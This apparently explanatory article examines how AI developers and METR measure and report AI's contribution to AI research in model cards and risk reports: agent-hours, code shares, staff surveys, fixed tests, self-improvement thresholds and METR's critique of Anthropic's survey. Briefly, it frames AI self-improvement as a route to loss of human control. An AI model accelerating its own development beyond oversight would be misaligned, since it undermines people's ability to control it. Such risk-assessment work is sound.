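# Shared task vocabularies for reporting what AI can do and where it is used in model cards and risk reports

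## Model cards, risk reports and task vocabularies

A model card is a public document in which a developer describes what its AI model is for, how it tested the model and where the model falls short. In a risk report, a developer argues how much danger its models pose, often covering several models together and the developer's own use of them. Both contain claims about the work a model can do, such as debugging software or planning a laboratory experiment, and about how much it helps people do that work. Each developer chooses its own words for the work and the help, so a reader comparing two documents often cannot tell whether they describe the same thing.

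One proposed remedy is a task vocabulary, a list of named and defined tasks that several authors use when they report on AI, with a common scale for AI's part in each task. O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, lists the tasks that make up each occupation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have used its categories to sort records of what people do with their AI products. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI published a task list for the narrower field of AI research.

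### From the short card to the risk report

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one to two pages. Their immediate concern was that models can make more errors for some groups than for others. Commercial face-analysis systems had made more mistakes on darker-skinned women, and these errors were discovered only after companies had deployed the systems. The card has nine sections: the model's basic details, its intended use, the factors that may change its performance (demographic group, camera, lighting), the metrics, the evaluation data, the training data, the results for each group, ethical considerations, and caveats.

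The proposal included two example cards. The first was for a program that detects smiles in photographs. According to its figures, the program's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The second was for a program that scores online comments for toxicity. It compared an early version, which did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", with a later one that did better. Each program does only one task, so a reader of the smile detector's card, for example, knows which task the error rates refer to.

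In *AI Risk Profiles*, Sherman and Eisenberg (2024) argued that model cards suit multi-purpose systems, such as general-purpose language models, less well because unintended uses are a central worry. They also argued that the cards do not standardise what developers disclose about risk. Both work at Credo AI, which has a commercial interest in such disclosures, but the point about unintended uses holds regardless.

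Practice also fell short of the 2018 design. By October 2022 Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, held 74,970 model repositories. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found a card in 32,111 of them, fewer than half, although those models drew 90.5% of all downloads. They searched each card for keywords that mark the usual sections. A training section appeared in 74.3% of cards, but limitations and evaluation sections, which a reader would need to judge what a model can do, appeared in only 17.4% and 15.4%. A section on environmental impact appeared in 2.0%. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were fuller, but only 47% of those had an evaluation section.

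Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very thin one. They compared these models' downloads over the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose moderately, which is some evidence that people notice cards, but it doesn't show whether reading the cards helped anyone judge the models better.

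For the most capable general-purpose models (frontier models), the card has since grown much larger. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the developers that publish "system cards", which cover the model together with the safeguards and tools around it, while Google kept the name "model card" and Microsoft wrote "transparency notes". Even a single company may use the names inconsistently. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction of "model card" to "system card" on page 13, then a few lines later refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card". Here, "model card" covers all of these documents.

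A risk report adds the argument that leads from test results to a conclusion about harm. Some developers publish it separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims that its developer did not intend) as "low" and refers the reader to the company's Risk Report of August 2026 for the reasoning. Google divides the material differently, with a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon and a 217-page safety report, by the count of the newsletter writer Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*. For each kind of misuse, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a threat model (an account of how someone could bring the harm about), an assessment and a conclusion. The part on loss of control also has a section for key assumptions. These arguments rest on claims about tasks. If a developer concludes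 that risk is low because its model cannot yet do a certain kind of work, that conclusion depends on what the developer counts as doing the work.

### Capability, use, uplift and autonomy

Developers make at least four different claims about a model and a task, and they often make several of them in one sentence.

Capability is what a model can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates tests of a model before its developer adds safeguards from tests with the safeguards in place. The model may answer a dangerous question fully in the first kind of test and refuse it in the second. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that these are the same model, released under two names with different levels of safeguards.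 A capability claim therefore has to specify the configuration as well as the model.

Use is what people or companies actually have a model do. The evidence comes from logs and surveys. Use does not always match capability. A model may pass every test of a task, yet nobody uses it for that task because of cost, company policy or habit. People may also give a model work that it does badly.

Uplift is how much better or faster a person does a task with AI than without it. The standard way to measure it is a controlled trial. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, one group gets an AI model, the other gets only web search, and both attempt the steps of a laboratory protocol. The difference between their results is the uplift. This figure depends on the comparison group, and would probably be smaller if the second group had last year's model. Other evidence of uplift has no comparison group.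 *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Anthropic's card on an exercise in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished a biological task within 16 hours without the model. That is the participants' own estimate of uplift, and people can misjudge how they would have done without the model.

Autonomy means that the model does the task without a human. A model can provide a high degree of uplift without autonomy. For example, an engineer using a model may finish a job in half the time even though the model could never complete it alone. A model may also do a job entirely alone and save no time, if it is slow or if the result then waits a week for computing power. Reports of autonomy also need to state the setting, since a model that works unattended in a test may have a person watching every step inside a company.

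In the executive summary for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic combines three kinds of claim in one sentence. It writes that the model's capabilities in AI research are at or slightly above those of an earlier model (capability), that the model is "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers" (autonomy), and that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI (company-wide uplift). Each claim could be true while the others were false. For example, a company could double its pace without replacing any researchers. Google separates two such claims in its report on Gemini 4 Argon. One finding is that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and another is that some components of the work "are getting automated, but humans remain involved".

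### The five parts of a task vocabulary

To make such claims precise, a vocabulary needs a list of tasks, a definition of each one, a scale for AI's role in each task, a rule for weighting the tasks, and a rule on what counts as evidence. Suppose, for example, that a developer writes in a model card that "the model substantially assists with debugging."

"Debugging" may mean correcting a line that other software has already flagged, or spending a week finding out why the training of a large model has become unstable. A good list separates the two and defines where each task starts and ends. Without such definitions, rater agreement (how often independent raters give the same task the same level) is likely to be lower. The list also needs broad coverage, meaning that its tasks account for a large share of the real work. Otherwise, a developer could report heavy automation on every listed task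 even though the list omits choosing which experiments to run.

The term "substantially assists" needs a scale to define it. A simple scale might have four steps: AI plays no part, AI helps a person who does the task, AI does the task and a person checks it, or AI does the task alone. Epoch AI's scale has six, from 0 (not used) to 5 (autonomous). Adding steps allows finer distinctions but gives raters more room to disagree.

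A summary figure for a list of tasks depends on how the tasks are weighted. If AI does six of 20 tasks with a person checking, and those six take up 12% of staff hours, the figure is 30% when every task counts the same and 12% when tasks count by staff hours. The figure is the sum of *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ over all tasks, where *x*ᵢ is 1 if AI reaches the chosen level on task *i* and 0 if it does not, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. Sherman and Eisenberg met the same difficulty with lists of risks, where a plain count treats a remote danger and an everyday one as equal, while a scoring system brings in the scorer's own priorities. Weighting by staff hours also means that a task's weight shrinks as AI takes it over, because people spend fewer hours on it. A developer can avoid this by fixing the weights at a stated date, but they then slowly go out of date.

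The rule on evidence specifies what may support a rating. Test scores, activity logs, staff surveys and expert judgement can all lead to the same rating, but some deserve more trust than others. With all five parts, the invented claim about debugging could become the following entry, which is also invented.

| Part of the entry | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Task | Repair a failed training run |
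| Definition | Starts when a run stops or triggers an alert; ends when the run has resumed and stayed stable for one hour. Excludes replacement of hardware |
| Level | AI does the task and a person checks it |
| Result | AI reached this level or higher in 118 of 200 cases (59%) |
| Weight | 4% of research staff hours, fixed in January 2026 |
| Evidence | Random sample of 200 from 1,140 logged failures; two engineers rated each case from the logs |
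| Model version | "Model X 2.1", internal configuration without the public safeguards |
| Dates covered | 1 July to 30 September 2026 |

The entry is a claim about how the model was used and how much autonomy it had. It gives no figure for uplift, because nobody timed engineers who worked without the model, and it does not establish how the model would do on another company's systems. Readers can work out the uncertainty, because a random sample of 200 has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points either way. An outside reviewer with access to the logs could also show that the entry is wrong, which would be harder with the vague sentence because it was compatible with almost any result.

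### Comparison and its main difficulty

Advocates of common formats say they allow comparison between developers and over time. Mitchell and colleagues wanted readers to be able to compare candidate models, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues expected the lack of a standard structure to confuse organisations choosing between products. The Frontier Model Forum found that evaluations of frontier models differ substantially in methods, purpose and terminology, and called a shared understanding a key first step.

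Wording differs from one document to another. Anthropic reports on "AI R&D capabilities" and Google on "ML R&D", while the contents list of *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of an OpenAI card, has "AI Self-Improvement". The three headings overlap, but a reader can't tell from them by how much. Comparison over time can also fail within a single document. Mowshowitz complained that Google compared Gemini 4 Argon with different older Google models in different places, so that the new model always came out ahead, and that he often could not tell what a score meant. If Google had to report the same tasks at every release, it would have less freedom to choose its comparisons.

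The main worry about a shared vocabulary is that developers can use the same label for different measurements. One developer might rate "repair a failed training run" from logs and another from a staff survey, and both would report the same level. Readers would then compare the two ratings more confidently than if the wording differed, because different wording would suggest that the measurements might differ too.

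Research on model cards already includes two results that are hard to compare because the studies used different methods. Liang and colleagues searched 32,111 cards for keywords that mark a section and found an evaluation section in 15.4% of them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) took 100 cards, looked for eleven categories of content, graded each for completeness, and reported evaluation metrics in more than 90% of the cards. The nearly sixfold difference could arise even if practice changed little in the roughly three years between them. *AI Transparency Atlas* also found that cards frequently mentioned safety evaluation but rarely described it in depth, so even a section with an agreed heading can contain very little.

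From the start, Mitchell and colleagues thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that model cards could be standardised enough to prevent misleading accounts of results, whether intended or not. They wanted third-party audits alongside the cards.

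## How developers report AI's part in their own research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported in 2026 on how much AI contributes to building AI, but they used different measures, including hours of agent time, lines of code and employees' own estimates. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, tracks AI self-improvement alongside biological, chemical and cyber risk, partly because it could make AI harder for people to control.

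### Work handed to agents

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal, set the previous autumn, of an "automated research intern". The announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge the results. OpenAI bases the claim on its own measurements and does not name a score at which a system counts as an intern.

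One of those measurements is agent time. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent running time for every eight hours of human work. Before June, total agent time had been below total human time. The figure counts running time, so an afternoon an agent spends on a dead end adds as much as an afternoon spent finding a serious bug. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The human total includes managers and people who build infrastructure, because OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher.

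OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at researchers' tasks, and it grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed for them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. This figure covers only successful tasks with a clear outcome, so it excludes tasks on which the agent failed even with help and tasks that researchers never gave to an agent. The interventions do not contradict the claim about the intern, since the definition allows for human direction. But the definition also includes tasks of a few days, which are longer than any in this group.

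OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks. In January, most of the tokens went to research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of output tokens. Token counts are a weak guide to importance, because a decision to abandon a research direction may take one paragraph and a routine software change may take thousands of lines. The chart also leaves out human work, so readers can't tell what share of planning or debugging the agents do.

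Anthropic also publishes a success rate, but it defines success more strictly. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, a session with its coding agent counts as a success only if a Claude model judges that the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. If the interventions at OpenAI were mostly corrections, more than half of OpenAI's successes in the four-to-eight-hour group would count as failures under Anthropic's rule.

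### Share of code

In the same essay, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged to production as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its system for attributing lines has gaps and because the remaining lines include auto-generated code. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that estimate also covers scripts and experimental code.

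An earlier version of the higher estimate was disputed. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and articles later reported that he said this had come true at Anthropic. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rejected that claim in its post *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Outsiders can't settle such a dispute unless the company specifies which code it counts and how it decides who wrote a line.

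In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. That figure is old for this field, and it covers all of Google's new code, not just the code for AI research.

Even if the figure of 80% of code were current and accurate, it would not mean that AI does 80% of the research. Anthropic's figure covers its production codebase, which includes software for products such as the claude.ai website, but leaves out the scripts and experimental code that researchers use to try out ideas. A one-line change to how a model learns may also matter more than a thousand lines of a display tool.

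Research also involves much more than code. Anthropic divides the building of a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). It reports that large gaps remain between Claude and people in choosing goals for both kinds of work. The share of code written by AI does not measure these gaps.

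Finally, a project's other steps limit how much it gains from faster coding. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a step takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. For example, if coding takes 30% of a research project's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the project runs about 1.36 times as fast. Even instant coding would only bring this to 1.43. The rest of the time goes to steps such as reviewing code, waiting for computing power and interpreting results. Anthropic has found that human code review has become a bottleneck, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

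### From more code to faster progress

A high share of AI-written code does not necessarily mean that fewer lines come from other sources. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of them, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times the typical engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. It also describes the baseline as 2024 in one passage and as 2021–2025 in another. The choice affects the multiple because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025.

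For a measure closer to useful output, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This restriction is sensible because AI also leads people to do work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Those four years do not count as time saved, because nobody would have done the work without AI.

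The poll has no control group and measures uplift as respondents perceived it. Anthropic expects the true uplift to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases in their answers. It also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

Anthropic's test for a sustained doubling of pace due to AI applies to the company as a whole. Claude Opus 5.5 did not meet it in September 2026. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had also concluded that the model did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration.

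Within about six months, one company reported eight times as much code, four times as much output by its researchers' own estimate, and less than a doubling of its pace. These results are compatible because an engineer can merge far more code without the models improving any faster, and a researcher can finish projects sooner and then wait for computing power. The change in pace is also the hardest of the three to measure, because someone must estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI while its staff and computing power were also changing. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its count of experiments. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly since 2025.

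### Tests on fixed tasks

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by giving every model the same tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five such tests in its section on AI self-improvement. The one closest to daily research uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41. Six of the tasks involve finding misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without a hint about what to look for. The other four tests cover code for OpenAI's own chips, training a small language model, further training existing open models, and data-science competitions.

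None of the five tests covers the choice of a research question. OpenAI also warns that the test with the small language model does not show that a model can design and operate training runs at the scale of OpenAI's main models. Results are also hard to compare over time because the company introduced this set of tests only in July 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol. It had dropped two older tests, one because models were approaching the maximum score and the other because some of its problems could not be solved under the test conditions.

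Anthropic runs a comparable test on every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

OpenAI's test with a small language model also rewards faster training. The score is the fraction of the original training time removed, so a speed-up of *s* times scores 1 − 1/*s*. The best human solution scores 72.38%, a speed-up of about 3.6 times, and Anthropic's 52 times would score about 98%. But the results are still not comparable. OpenAI's model has to reach a target quality and may change how the training works, whereas Anthropic's must pass fixed correctness checks. The possible speed-up also depends heavily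 on how inefficient the starting code was, which Anthropic gives as a reason for not reading the 52 times as a speed-up of real training.

Anthropic has also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in research, which is harder to measure. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for an earlier model. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's choice had been strong, Claude's suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The 64% figure therefore depends on having selected moments when researchers made mistakes, and the test is more useful for comparing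 models than for comparing Claude with people.

### Thresholds

Each developer also sets thresholds at which it promises stronger safeguards or other action. In the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level in self-improvement when its effect, measured against how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, equals giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman research-scientist agent or several months of sustained progress at a rate that produces a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

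According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), no model in that family reached High in self-improvement, and OpenAI concluded the same about GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later it announced the research intern. Both statements can be true, because an intern is more junior than a mid-career engineer, but OpenAI has not published a scale showing how far apart the two are. The Astra card is also inconsistent about the model's debugging score. The main text places it below the indicative threshold for High, while an appendix of 22 September places it below the threshold for Critical. Readers who see only the appendix could conclude that Astra might have reached High.

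A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, criticises OpenAI's Critical level as too permissive because it requires a fivefold acceleration, while Anthropic uses a twofold one. It also objects that OpenAI does not define a "generational" improvement, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 card without an outside evaluator. The last objection also applies to the GPT-6 Astra card. The outside evaluators SecureBio and Irregular tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities, but the self-improvement section reports only OpenAI's own tests.

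The post proposes halting development when a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months. An independent body would judge this using METR's measure, so all developers would face the same threshold. However, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours on this measure and said this was near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Two months of work is about 20 times as long, so the proposal would require tests that METR did not yet have.

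Google does not define its thresholds as a multiple of the past rate of AI progress. The February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework has one level for a model that accelerates AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and another for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration.

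### Which figures can be compared

Every figure in the table comes from the developer itself.

| Figure | What it counts | Denominator or baseline | How the developer measured it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays (August 2026) | Hours that agents ran | Hours of human work in the research organisation | Records of agent use | Whether the work was useful |
| OpenAI: over half needed help (2026) | Successful tasks with at least one intervention | Successful tasks of 4–8 hours with a clear outcome | AI classifier | Failed tasks; work not given to agents |
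| OpenAI: chart of research tasks (January–August 2026) | Agent tokens by type of work | Total agent tokens | Classification by Epoch AI's list | Human work of each type |
| OpenAI: 78.05% (September 2026) | Bugs solved | 41 bugs from past experiments | Internal test | Choice of research questions; large training runs |
| Anthropic: over 80% of code (May 2026) | Lines credited to Claude | All lines merged to production | Attribution system | Experimental scripts; all work other than code |
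| Anthropic: 8 times the code (second quarter of 2026) | Lines merged per engineer per day | The same in 2024 | Code records | Quality and value of the code |
| Anthropic: 4 times the output (March 2026) | Respondents' own estimates | Imagined output without AI | Poll of 130 research staff; median | Delays elsewhere in the company |
| Anthropic: 52 times the speed (April 2026) | Speed of training code | The starting code | Internal test | Choice of goals; real training runs |
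| Anthropic: less than a sustained doubling (September 2026) | Pace of AI development | Estimated pace without AI | Internal measures | Which tasks AI does |
| Google: over a quarter of code (October 2024) | New code from AI | All new code at Google | Company figure | All work other than code |
| Google: no significant acceleration (2026) | End-to-end pace of AI research | Pace without such acceleration | Internal assessment | Which tasks AI does |

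Comparisons are safest when one developer runs the same test on different models. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 41 bugs, and Claude Mythos Preview did better than Claude Opus 4 on the same training code. The share of Anthropic's merged code attributed to AI can also be compared over time, because its rise from low single digits to over 80% is far too large for gaps in attribution to explain.

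Comparisons between companies are much weaker. The two code shares have similar units but are 19 months apart, and Anthropic counts lines merged to production while Google counted new code that engineers had accepted. OpenAI's 3.1 and Anthropic's fourfold output are both multiples of human work, but OpenAI's figure measures an input, agent hours, while Anthropic's measures finished work. Comparing them therefore doesn't show which company gets more from AI.

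The findings on overall pace are the most comparable, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's Critical level all refer to the speed of AI progress, but the cut-offs differ. If AI tripled a company's rate of progress for several months, the company would pass Anthropic's twofold test but fall short of OpenAI's fivefold one. Whether Google would call that increase "significant" is a matter of judgement.

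### The case for separate measures

Developers have good reasons to keep their own measures. A company needs to know when its models will change its own work, and that work is the best place to look. OpenAI's 41 bugs come from its experiments, and one of its other tests uses its own chips, so its researchers can relate a high score directly to their work. A public set of bugs would be less relevant to any one company, and models might learn the answers in training.

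The companies' thresholds also differ, and each company's measure should suit the decision it informs. Anthropic's test of whether the pace has doubled needs evidence about the whole company, which no collection of separate tasks can supply. OpenAI's High level depends on how much a model helps each researcher, so debugging tests are a reasonable early signal. If both companies had to report only a common figure, each might have a worse basis for deciding when to strengthen its safeguards. A fixed common test could also go out of date quickly, as OpenAI's older tests did.

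These arguments are strongest for decisions inside a company and weaker for governments and the public, who have to judge several companies at once. OpenAI published its figures partly to help the field move toward shared standards of measurement, and it wants the law to require developers to track their progress toward AI that improves itself. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A rule that applies to every developer needs at least one quantity that all of them report in the same way.

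Developers could report such a quantity and keep their own tests. When OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by Epoch AI's list, it did not have to change its thresholds or its test of 41 bugs. If another developer sorted its own tokens by the same list, readers could compare how the two companies' agents divide their work, provided both companies counted tokens and assigned categories the same way.

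## METR's two reviews of company evidence, May 2026

In May 2026 METR published two outside reviews of what AI companies reported about AI's role in research. The first, on 8 May, covered one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. The second, on 19 May, was METR's own report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, although AI companies give it model access and tokens. It also saw material that the public did not, so ordinary readers would probably find the companies' claims harder to assess than METR did.

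### Anthropic's case and its staff survey

In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". The worry is that AI could speed up work on weapons, energy or AI itself so much that power shifts suddenly between countries or people lose control of the models doing the work. Anthropic's argument rested on one premise, that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not fully automate research in any key field. Because Anthropic understood AI research best, it examined that field in detail and used it as an "early proxy" for the others.

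Anthropic's tests could no longer establish this premise. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of AI research problems. It scored 0.613 on another set, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that it matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also plotted how fast its models were improving and found fairly steady progress, but had low confidence in that result. The conclusion therefore depended mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

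Anthropic asked 16 staff whether the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act and work through long tasks). According to Anthropic, none of them thought it did. Staff said that the model could not complete a week-long, loosely defined task by itself, and that it had too little information about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of their own productivity gain from the model ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling.

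### METR's objections to the survey

For the review, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and described its later contact with respondents. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR graded each objection as minor, significant or critical. None was critical, meaning that none led METR to reject the report's main conclusion.

METR raised a significant objection to how Anthropic counted the answers. The lowest option on the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five of the 16 respondents at first chose something else. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR then learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic replied that this person "was clearly answering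 something different". METR did not think this justified writing that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. It thought an accurate summary would have reported 15 answers below 50% after follow-up and one missing answer.

The question also defined the work loosely. At least some of the five had a different threshold in mind from the one Anthropic intended, even though they all work at Anthropic. "Entry-level" refers to L4, a grade at Anthropic, and researchers on the lowest grade elsewhere may do different work. If Anthropic had listed what an L4 researcher does and defined each task, respondents would have been less likely to imagine different jobs.

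A smaller problem was that Anthropic's published summary left out the word "modest." The question put to staff specified "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, so a model that needed extensive new software to replace a researcher would fail it but might pass the published version. METR therefore thought the summary slightly overstated the result.

The answer options were also too coarse, a problem METR graded as significant. A respondent who gave the model a 45% chance of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months had to tick the same box as one who gave it a 0.1% chance. Anthropic's summary would have been the same even if all fifteen respondents had put the chance at 40%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting respondents write in any percentage.

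METR graded the questionnaire's framing as a minor issue. Anthropic had titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff in the introduction that it would help rule ASL-4, the safety level above the one that applied to Opus 4.6, in or out. The label on the most important table referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it plausible that such wording nudged staff towards answers that made the model look weaker. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, which could have had the same effect, since an employee may find an unwelcome answer harder to defend in conversation. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

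The small sample was another minor issue. If the fifteen participants had been a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff, up to 18% of the staff could have thought that the model met the threshold even with none of the fifteen saying so, at the 95% confidence level (solving (1 − *q*)¹⁵ = 0.05 for *q*). Anthropic instead chose participants from several kinds of role to make the group more representative, so the true uncertainty is harder to state.

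METR doubts whether staff can judge such questions, and a larger sample would not remove that doubt. In its controlled trial of early 2025, developers overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points. That error made AI look more useful than it was, whereas the framing of Anthropic's survey would tend to make the model look less capable. The two effects may partly cancel out, but nobody has measured either in this survey.

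### Acceleration without full automation

METR's broadest objection was that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. AI might take over all the execution, including engineering, running experiments and analysing results, while people still chose the direction of research. METR argued that this could massively speed up AI progress and carry the same risks as full automation. Under Amdahl's law, if choosing the direction takes 10% of a project's time and AI makes everything else almost instant, the project runs nearly ten times as fast. Limits on computing power would reduce that figure, but the gain could still be large even if the model could not replace a researcher.

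In the same chapter, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic judged that its models could do neither, but its only evidence on acceleration was the staff's productivity estimates and the plots of model progress in which it had low confidence.

A survey question about replacing a whole person cannot detect partial automation of this kind. If Anthropic had rated each research task separately, METR could have seen whether AI was taking over execution while people kept the planning. To estimate how much AI would speed up research, METR would also have needed to know how much time each task takes and which tasks hold up the others.

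METR raised a similar objection to the proxy. It thought Anthropic was probably right that danger would show up in AI research earlier than in other fields, but it wanted an explicit argument. Anthropic could, for example, have compared AI with human experts in several fields or run uplift trials in each. Even a complete list of AI research tasks would not supply this evidence, because it would contain no tasks from biology or weapons engineering.

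### Why METR still agreed with the conclusion

In the post accompanying the review, METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the "very low" rating based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because its own tests of Opus 4.6 indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and because no credible report had appeared, after months of public use, of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of science.

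METR also drew on unpublished material from Anthropic, including an analysis of how staff used the model, scores on a general capability index and examples of the model's mistakes. METR counted this as meaningful evidence of lower risk but still needed the outside evidence to call the risk very low.

The lack of public reports is good evidence that no scientific field has been fully automated, because that would be hard to hide. It is weaker evidence that no company has doubled the speed of its research, because outsiders rarely see that happen. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but said it was uncertain whether this was enough to consider the risk low.

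METR wrote two versions of the review, dated 27 April. The original covers Anthropic's report as it stood at the time. The updated version drops the objections about the missing answer and the word "modest", because METR expected Anthropic to correct both. METR recommends that readers use the original. Under the terms of this pilot, Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it allowed publication without redactions. In future, METR wants such rights to cover only redactions.

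By the time of its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic saw signs that its models' ability to do automated research was accelerating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). METR had found that the February argument left out this possibility. Anthropic had also reworded its threshold for automated AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found the new wording acceptable but harder to parse. He also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report, though it has the authority to do so.

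### METR's own survey of technical workers

Three days after the review, METR (2026) published a survey in which it tried to avoid some of these faults. Between February and April 2026, 349 technical workers responded, of whom 129 were academics or PhD students, 87 were software engineers, 71 were researchers and 48 were founders or managers. METR recruited them mainly through GitHub, academic directories, its own staff and their contacts, and the social network X. They are therefore not a sample of staff at the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the survey as a separate project.

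METR's main innovation was to ask about speed and value separately. A speed question measures how much longer the same tasks would take without AI. For value, METR used three questions about how much more useful a person's work had become. In one, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

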